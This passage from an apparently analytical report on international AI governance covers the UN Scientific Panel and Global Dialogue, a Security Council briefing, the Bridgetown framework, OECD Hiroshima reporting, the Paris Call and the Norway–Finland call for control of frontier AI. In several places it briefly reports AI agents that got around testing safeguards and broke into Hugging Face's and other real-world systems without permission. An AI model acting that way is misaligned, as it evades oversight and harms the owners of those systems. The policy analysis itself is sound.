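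However, the General Assembly does not have to decide by consensus. Governments usually seek it because a text that everyone accepts has more political weight, but any member can ask for a vote. The Assembly can therefore choose between a weaker text with broad support and a stronger one that some important countries reject. The second happened when it appointed the Panel.

### The vote on the Panel

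More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and on 13 February 2026 the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the Panel an overreach by the UN.

The result was lopsided, but the 117 countries in favor were only 61% of the UN's members, and 72 countries did not vote. Those countries may have been opposed, indifferent or absent, so the result does not show that the whole world approved. It did show that the United States could not stop the Assembly from setting up an AI body. Six months earlier, the need for consensus had given the United States a chance to weaken the resolution. By February it could only accept the list or lose the vote.

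The Panel reviews existing research, and winning a vote did not give it the power to order governments or companies to hand over information. Most leading developers are American, and what they know about their unreleased models is often what the Panel would most need. The Panel could write its September brief on AI agents partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened. If companies stopped publishing such accounts, the Panel would have to rely on outside research, which usually covers older models.

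So far the Panel has produced more than its critics might have expected. It delivered its first report less than five months after the vote and published its brief on AI agents about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. It held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), and issued another brief there on testing models in local languages. The members may not recommend policy, so governments have to decide what to do with these findings, and they are supposed to start in the Dialogue.

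### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue opened in July 2026 with nearly 4,000 participants, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the first session. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table". He later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion on AI governance before. That number is close to the advisory body's 118. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the Dialogue closed much of the gap in attendance.

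It is easier to get governments to attend than to get them to agree. Estonia's ambassador told the participants that the aim was to understand their differences better and find areas of convergence, and that nobody expected to eliminate the differences. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), by researchers at New York University, had suggested a more ambitious aim, a roadmap with several annexes. The first annex would have been a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk, minimum transparency requirements and thresholds above which developers would have to disclose information. In November Guterres was still asking governments to start talks on most of these things.

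Governments and other groups had sent about 1,600 written submissions before the meeting. Governments ranked capacity-building first, which means developing the skills, data, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI and manage its risks. Most other groups ranked safety first. If governments set the agenda, work on development could therefore crowd out work on catastrophic risk.

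Developing countries have good reasons for their priority. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could add about 4% to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade under the right conditions, The Straits Times reported. For a poor country, missing that growth is a more certain loss than a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. South Korea, a rich country that makes many of the memory chips AI needs, told the General Assembly in September that it wanted a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

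Some of this spending would also make the world safer. A country with its own testing laboratory can find faults that a foreign developer missed, and one with an incident response team can contain an attack before it spreads. Guterres wants his proposed fund to help countries test AI systems under local conditions. But cheap computing power and better data do not reduce catastrophic risk by themselves, and could slightly increase it if they helped more people run powerful models without safeguards.

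The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows how aid and safety can support each other. Since the early 1990s, rich countries have paid into a fund that helps developing countries stop using chemicals that destroy ozone. Developing countries accepted limits on these chemicals, the fund covered much of the cost, and every UN member eventually joined the treaty. The AI proposals, by contrast, would help developing countries without requiring anything in return. States could add a duty, for instance by making money for computing power conditional on reporting serious incidents.

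Guterres's agenda in Geneva was broad. He named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, and spent more of the passage on safety discussing child protection than frontier systems. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use. These are real problems that give more governments and voters a reason to care about AI rules. But a two-day meeting that tries to cover them all has little time for the hard details of testing a frontier model.

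Other critics think that the UN and similar bodies pay too much attention to frontier risks. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* summarises discussions in which participants warned that this emphasis could hide harms that communities already suffer. They wanted governments to work together on those harms now instead of waiting for agreement on concepts. Gill took a middle position before Bridgetown. Goldberg quoted him as saying that frontier risks matter but that danger also arises wherever people use AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions. Work on frontier risks and work on current harms conflict less in practice than in speeches, since an incident-reporting system can record both a chatbot that harms a child and an agent that breaks into a bank, but they compete for money and the few people who can test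 advanced models.

Civil society groups also object that governments alone will negotiate any common text, although the groups can send submissions and speak at the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek agreement on priorities through consultations among states, before a formal review of the Global Digital Compact. Most non-government submissions put safety first, so excluding non-government groups from the final stage could change the result. Governments can reply that they answer to their citizens in a way that companies and campaign groups do not, but this is a weak defence for unelected governments.

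### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council had been discussing AI since 2023, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it.

France first had to explain why AI was the Council's business. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses. Since the Council already deals with biological and chemical weapons, a technology that helped more people make them would fall within its remit. This reasoning applies better to misuse than to loss of control, for which the Council has no precedent. However, the UN Charter lets the Council decide for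 itself what threatens international peace.

Bengio told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, Xinhua reported. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

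Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify compliance.

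Such a ban would add little to the existing treaty ban on biological weapons. It would be more useful if it required governments to make AI companies test their models for this ability and block dangerous answers. Governments are more likely to reach early agreement on incident reporting. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for it, and a government can report an accident without limiting its own AI industry.

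Support from company heads publicized the proposals, but it is not neutral evidence that they are right, because common standards would also bind rivals, and a large company can more easily pay for tests and audits than a new one can. The industry is also divided. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called in September for slower development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta supported rapid progress, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Altman conceded that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Hürriyet Daily News reported.

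The meeting was a briefing, and the Council took no decision. A binding resolution was never likely because the United States opposed global governance. But Bengio and the company heads had at least put their warnings to governments that could act on them. Interest was already high, and 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in his speech.

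Relying on the Security Council would weaken the argument that the UN is fairer than a small group of countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo could speak there because it held one of the ten temporary seats, but it had no veto, unlike the United States and China. States have an equal voice only in the General Assembly, which cannot bind them. To avoid this problem, a UN framework would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, national laws or a separate treaty.

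### The Bridgetown proposal

Guterres chose voluntary cooperation at the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended on 23 November 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung. Gill told Goldberg that Barbados was a good place for the summit because AI safety debates often centre on the countries that develop the most advanced systems. Military AI was not on the agenda.

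In his speech, Guterres asked member states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He wanted it to include every region of the world and to have independent, credible oversight. At the end of the summit, he told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for states to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX. A government could satisfy this second request with a few meetings, without the finished framework that the first requires by late 2027.

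The proposal has five main elements:

- **Common testing.** Countries would use similar methods and terms to test AI models, so that they could compare results.
- **Transparency.** Developers would have to meet basic requirements to disclose information about their systems.
- **Independent evaluation.** People outside the company would assess the most advanced models.
- **Incident reporting.** Governments would tell one another about serious incidents, and perhaps also about near misses, in which an accident almost happened.
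- **Support for poorer states.** Countries without the necessary skills or equipment would get help to test AI and respond to incidents.

Gill described the framework as a structure for countries to build their own safety systems, and neither he nor Guterres wants identical rules everywhere. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore found that a new model would help a user attack a power grid. If countries used common testing methods, Kenya's regulator could understand the result and act on it without repeating the tests. Kenya might ban the model, while Brazil might allow it with extra safeguards. Gill also suggested that countries could cover the remaining risks through insurance or by preparing for failures they could not prevent.

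Such a framework would be quicker to agree than a treaty, because no parliament would have to ratify it and no government would have to give up its own approach. Countries could also change the tests as AI improved, and give parts of the framework legal force at home. Mottley wanted the power to switch off an AI system to be a condition of buying it. If many countries wrote that condition into their contracts, companies would have a commercial reason to accept it. Barbados and its neighbours are too small a market to have much influence alone, but they would have a great deal if they acted with India, Brazil and the EU.

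The weakest element is independent evaluation. Guterres has not said who would do it or how the evaluators would get access to a model before its release. A company could refuse them access, and under a voluntary framework it would face no penalty unless a national law imposed one. The companies that refused might also have the most to hide. The Global Network Initiative raises similar doubts in its summary, noting that countries and companies can ignore most of today's international arrangements for AI safety. Incident reporting has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a government may hide an accident that embarrasses it or one of its companies.

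A framework led by the UN would probably do more to help willing countries than to restrain unwilling ones. It could still save lives, because a bank or a hospital that learns of a new kind of attack in time can protect itself, whether or not the country where the attack began has joined. But a shared safety test would not remove the incentive to race, and two rivals might still release a model they both knew was dangerous.

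### Money and what has followed

Guterres had proposed a global AI fund before the Bridgetown summit. In February 2026, he told a meeting in New Delhi that he wanted $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The hosts in Bridgetown repeated the target of about $3 billion in first pledges, but their closing declaration named no donors.

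A $3 billion fund is small if the aim is to help countries catch up in AI. It equals about 0.6% of the nearly half a trillion dollars that, by Guterres's figure, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. Divided equally among the advisory body's 118 countries, the fund would give each about $25 million. That would not buy a computing cluster for training frontier models, which the advisory body had thought it unrealistic to promise. But it could pay for a small testing team and an incident response centre for several years, so the fund could do more for safety than for competition if donors contributed and governments spent the money that way.

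Berliner Zeitung reported that, as of 24 November, neither the United States nor China was known to have committed to the framework, and it was unclear which other states would formally support it. Head Topics had reported before the summit that a senior diplomat would represent the United States and that Chinese experts were due to attend.

All UN members can next discuss the proposal together at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host an AI summit in June, and the United Kingdom will host the G20 summit in Manchester in December, shortly after Guterres's one-year deadline. Gill wants to use these meetings to put common ideas into practice.

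Guterres will not be in office for any of them, since his term ends on 31 December 2026. He said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to control of AI, Mediafax reported, but the UN has not yet chosen that successor. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, which makes the appointment, and a recommendation needs nine votes and no veto. The Council held its tenth informal secret ballot on 30 November without agreeing on a candidate, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

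Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 members in favour and 4 against, but two of the four were permanent members that could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had 8 in favour and 5 against, with one permanent member among the opponents. She would therefore need one more vote, and that member would have to drop its opposition.

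No Secretary-General has ever left without a replacement, and the UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy, as Cyprus Mail's *UN faces unprecedented leadership vacuum as Guterres exit looms* (2026) explained. The Security Council might name an acting chief, or the General Assembly might try to extend Guterres's term. A caretaker could keep the UN's AI office running but would have less authority to press presidents and company heads for money or commitments. The second Dialogue will go ahead either way because the Assembly has already scheduled it, and member states can open talks on the framework without waiting for a new Secretary-General.

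## The case for starting with the OECD and willing states

Governments that do not want to wait for 193 states to agree, or for a new Secretary-General, can begin with fewer countries. The 38 OECD countries, or a smaller group of volunteers, have fewer disagreements to settle. Many of them have similar laws on privacy, product safety and company liability, and several have public institutes that test AI models. They could agree on a rule, find out whether it works and let other countries join later.

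The dates give some support to the argument that smaller groups can act faster than the UN. An OECD expert group first met in September 2018, and the Council adopted the OECD AI Principles eight months later. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, its work on advanced AI, in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. UN members took 17 months to appoint the experts for a scientific panel after promising to create it. However, the comparison is biased towards the smaller groups, because writing principles is easier than setting up a new institution.

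The United States can block a text in the OECD. A group of willing states can act without the United States, but their agreement then leaves out the government with the most power over the leading developers.

### How the OECD Principles and definition spread

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 contain five values and five recommendations to governments. Under the values, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and be secure and safe. Someone should also be accountable for how it works. The recommendations ask governments to invest in research, support access to data and computing power, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate with other countries.

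In June 2019, a month after the OECD Council adopted the Principles, the G20 endorsed a text that drew on them. China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD, thereby accepted the same values. President Trump's first administration supported both texts.

OECD members revised the Principles in May 2024, partly because of the rise of AI that generates text and images. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. They also added passages on false information, the environment and making national rules compatible. The shutdown passage is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control, but it includes no test for whether a system can be shut down.

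The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a more direct effect on law. The 2023 version defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. It extends the 2019 version, which covered only systems with objectives defined by humans, to include systems with implicit objectives, which a system may pick up in training without anyone writing them down.

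The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define AI in almost the same words, and California's SB 53 uses a close variant. A product that counts as AI in the EU will therefore probably count as AI in California too, though the company's obligations still differ from law to law. Definitions spread easily because governments give up very little by adopting them, whereas they would give up much more by limiting what companies may build.

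### The Hiroshima code and how reporting works

The G7's code of conduct asks organisations that develop advanced AI to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release.
2. Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release.
3. Publish what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
4. Share information on risks and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
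6. Protect their systems against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff.
7. Help users to recognise AI-made content, for instance through watermarks.
8. Fund research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code had no system for finding out what companies were doing to follow it. In March 2024 the G7 agreed in its Trento Declaration to develop one with the OECD's help, according to the Brookings Institution. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it as the Hiroshima reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

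Participating organisations answer questions on seven themes: identifying risks, managing risks and protecting information, disclosure, governance and incident handling, labelling AI-made content, research spending, and work in the wider human interest. In the pilot of the current version, OECD staff checked that the organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it had answered every question and that its links worked, but not whether its answers were true (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). The OECD then publishes the whole report under the organisation's name.

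Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, and 25 took part over the whole year. Their reports varied in length, with 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon, according to a table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Long free-text answers made the reports hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP recommended tighter guidance, tools for filtering the reports, and more detail on auditing so that readers could distinguish what a company does from what it intends to do.

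The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and read how each one applies it. The questions are now tailored to model developers, companies that build applications on those models, and companies that only use them, and new questions cover AI agents. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and four more had appeared by the end of November.

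Of the 31 organisations that submitted reports, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those describe specific ways to identify the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. But only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. This gap is serious because a developer that tests a model by itself can miss failures like the break-ins of 2026. A government could use the figure to decide what to require of companies, even though it comes from the companies' own reports.

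### What the reports leave out and who did not file

The OECD says that it does not review, screen or verify Hiroshima reports before publishing them, and that a listing does not certify that an organisation follows the code. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information. This is sensible for a public document, since details of a security weakness would help attackers, but regulators would need a separate, private channel for much of what they most need to know about catastrophic risk.

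Participation is uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere filed reports in 2026, but by the end of November 2026 Meta, xAI and Chinese companies had filed none. Amazon filed in 2025 but had not yet filed under version 2.0. Google took part in 2025, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), and is probably the American organisation whose name is blank in the OECD's list for 2026.

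Of the 31 organisations, nine are French, seven are Japanese and six are American. Most do not build frontier AI, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in Korea. Their reports may help similar organisations to use AI more safely, but they have little bearing on a catastrophe that starts in a leading laboratory. Because careless developers have more reason not to take part, the published reports probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

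Most of the organisations that pledged to file a report have not yet done so. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete one. Six months later, only about 20 of them had, and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, was not among them. The rest may still file. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it has extended that date to 15 January 2027.

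### Whether companies keep voluntary AI commitments

Other voluntary commitments have a mixed record too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report their abilities publicly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring sheet to rate each company on public evidence that it had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half.

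The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may still have good security, and may have good reason to keep it secret. But the main weakness of a promise that nobody checks is that a government or customer cannot tell whether a company is keeping its defences secret or neglecting them.

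At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company was supposed to define the level at which risks would be intolerable and state what it would do if it could not keep them below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, including three from China. By the end of 2025, the testing group METR had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. The promise may have encouraged some of them to write one, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit.

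A published safety policy can still fail when a model is released. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, describing the release as experimental, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment, but the commitment contained no terms on who would settle such a dispute or what the penalty would be.

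Voluntary commitments therefore seem to produce documents more reliably than safe behaviour. The documents still have some value because legislators can make a common practice compulsory, and consumer-protection law in many countries lets regulators act against a company whose public statements are false.

### Lessons from energy, money laundering and tax

Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, argued in October 2026 that governments can build strong institutions quickly when a crisis forces them to (*IPS Journal*). In her experience, they succeeded when they focused on the problem and on what a new body had to do, rather than looking for the perfect institution. Her examples were the International Energy Agency, the Financial Action Task Force and the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax, all of which have close links to the OECD.

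The International Energy Agency is her best example of speed. Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and several other countries in October 1973, and oil-importing countries founded the agency within the OECD in November 1974. Its members must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, which they can release together in a crisis. But the founders had all felt the same shortage, and they could measure oil in barrels. Governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and have no equally simple unit for a model's danger.

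The Financial Action Task Force shows how a small group of countries can spread its rules. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it is based at the OECD in Paris. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members review one another's systems and the task force publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks become wary of doing business with listed countries, so their governments have a strong reason to improve. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the recommendations. However, China did not join until 2007, 18 years after the task force began, and a delay that long would be a serious problem for frontier AI.

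The tax agreement tested what happens when the United States leaves. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a company earns a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the company owes another €10 million. The country where it earned the profit can collect this first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A government therefore gained little by staying out, since another government could tax its companies anyway.

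President Trump's second administration rejected the agreement on its first day in office. In January 2026, the participating countries released a package that let groups with an American parent opt out of the second and third ways of collecting the tax, as Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* explains. The country where an American group earns its profit can still collect the €10 million. The tax survives for other countries' companies and partly for American ones, so Ramos's claim that the agreement had unravelled goes too far. Governments plan to review the effects of the exemption, probably by 2029.

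A similar exemption would do more damage in AI. A country that loses tax revenue from American companies can still tax everyone else. But if American developers were exempt from a safety rule, the rule would not cover most frontier models, any one of which could cause the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

Ramos proposed a new body, rather than the OECD, as the home for AI rules. Its members would first agree on its tasks and then give it the experts and budget it needed. She still recommended two working methods from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. The convention's members approve each country assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. They also accept different national laws that lead to comparable results. Under a similar AI agreement, Japan and France could regulate AI companies differently and still meet a common standard.

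Ramos also described a problem that even a small group would face. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, brings together officials with similar responsibilities. By contrast, few countries have an AI ministry, and she wrote that none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies. Negotiators at an AI body could therefore agree to a standard that nobody in their own government has the power to apply.

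### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Willing governments have also worked together outside the OECD, mainly through a series of AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It dealt with advanced AI and extreme risks, and it led to the *International AI Safety Report*. It also gave leading companies a place to present their safety plans, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The membership of the main declarations has changed at each summit since:

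| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | Signed | Signed |

In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, but their statement gave few specifics, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted. The Paris summit shifted the emphasis from safety to AI adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Paris declaration called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, and the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign it (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 2025).

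The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories but no concrete commitment to regulate AI. The United States signed it a day after Kratsios, the White House adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

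Supporters of small groups can point to the AI summits, whose texts became less specific about extreme risks as the number of signatories grew. But size explains only part of this record. Seoul had about as many signatories as Bletchley, yet China signed at Bletchley and not at Seoul. The hosts also chose broader subjects over time, and governments became more worried about falling behind in AI.

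### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to a smaller group on 9 November 2026. He brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text has three main commitments.

In the Call, governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public collection. For the technical work, they can draw on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes. The United States helped found that network in 2024, so American experts have already worked on common tests with several of the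 Call's signatories.

Under the second commitment, developers must disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the EU's AI Act and would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Governments accepted that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

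The third commitment covers warnings. Signatories want to classify incidents the same way and share information about them quickly. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees who fear retaliation.

Several promises are worded so that companies can avoid acting on them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company can refuse an evaluator without clearly breaking its promise. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. National authorities will set safety standards, and the text includes no shared limit on risk.

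The official copies of the text differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

The lists of signatories differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. According to ABC Color, all three countries had joined the meeting,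 so the Dutch list may include participants that did not sign. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention a signature.

Macron gave a total of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, which is more than either list includes. The Call is open to new endorsements, so other governments have probably joined since the launch.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026)). Six days later the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, signed a different agreement, on protecting the supply chains behind AI (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). The United States is therefore willing to work on AI in small groups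 when the aim is secure supplies, and it probably objects more to the Paris Call's content than to its format.

### Missing penalties and missing members

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* pointed out that the Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines and names no international authority that could order a company to stop. The Call also does not explain how to stop a system that runs on many servers at once. Developers would still control shutdowns, even when stopping a model would mean losing money or a lead over a rival.

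Defenders of the Call can reply that its signatories can enforce it at home. The parliaments of Canada or Norway could write the promises into law without waiting for every other signatory, and fine companies that broke them. Macron wants to make market access depend on the promises. But governments may choose very different laws. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). If the approaches differ too much, a small group loses the advantage of similar laws.

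The missing members are a harder problem. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the Call could be without broader support, especially from the United States and China. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for the American government's absence, because these companies can change their own practices without its permission. No Chinese company signed to make up for China's absence. Google and Meta can also still release a model that a signatory would hold back, so the incentive to race remains.

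Most of the world's states are absent as well, which weakens the group's claim to make rules for everyone. Supporters answer that latecomers can join. This answer is more convincing if the founders let new members change the rules, for example by reviewing them whenever membership grows. Otherwise, poorer countries would be given finished texts, which they have objected to at the UN. The OECD could also let organisations from more countries report under the Hiroshima framework, as Observatorio Global UDLAP wanted.

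Britain plans to take the work to a larger group in 2027, when it leads the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors must not get hold of dangerous AI. Britain's AI Security Institute intends to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

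The G20 would bring in the United States, China, India and Brazil, which together have far more influence over AI than the known signatories of the Paris Call. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the guardrails or block them. Britain could still adopt a stricter version with willing countries and offer the others its testing expertise until they are ready to join.

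## The case for a new international body that can verify

Guterres's framework and the Paris Call both rely on governments and companies to keep their promises. Some leaders and researchers think this is too weak because one broken promise could lead to a catastrophe. They want an international body to set limits on frontier AI and check whether states and companies follow them.

Verification matters partly because the more violations inspectors find, the smaller the penalty needed to deter them. In the earlier game with a prize of 10, a penalty just above 4.5 keeps both states careful if inspectors find every violation. If they find only half, the penalty has to be above 9 to deter equally well. If they find one in ten, it has to be above 45, and few governments would believe a threat that large.

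### The call by Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

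1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
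3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or consultations. For example, states could set one at the ability to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without human help. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Anews reported.

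The Call's 22 first signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. About half of the states were European. The others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories. One more country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 20 November the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

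Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the Call does not directly propose slowing AI down. The Call is therefore milder than what Altman, Amodei and Musk had asked for that month. Støre did say that companies should develop the most advanced models only at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperation.

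The Call leaves most of the hard decisions open. It is not binding, creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing system, as the Hindustan Times pointed out. It also does not say who would pay for the institution. "Enable verification" could mean inspectors with a right to enter data centres, or only shared methods that national authorities may use if they wish. The German-language report on cash.ch described a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks, which is more than the signatories agreed to explore.

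The testing demand also has a gap, because it covers only tests before release, which would have come too late to catch the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems while the agents were still in development.

Vague wording made it easier for 32 states to sign, since a government can agree to explore an institution without accepting inspections. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly conceded the point when the broadcaster NRK asked what a call would change. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

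### How nuclear safeguards work

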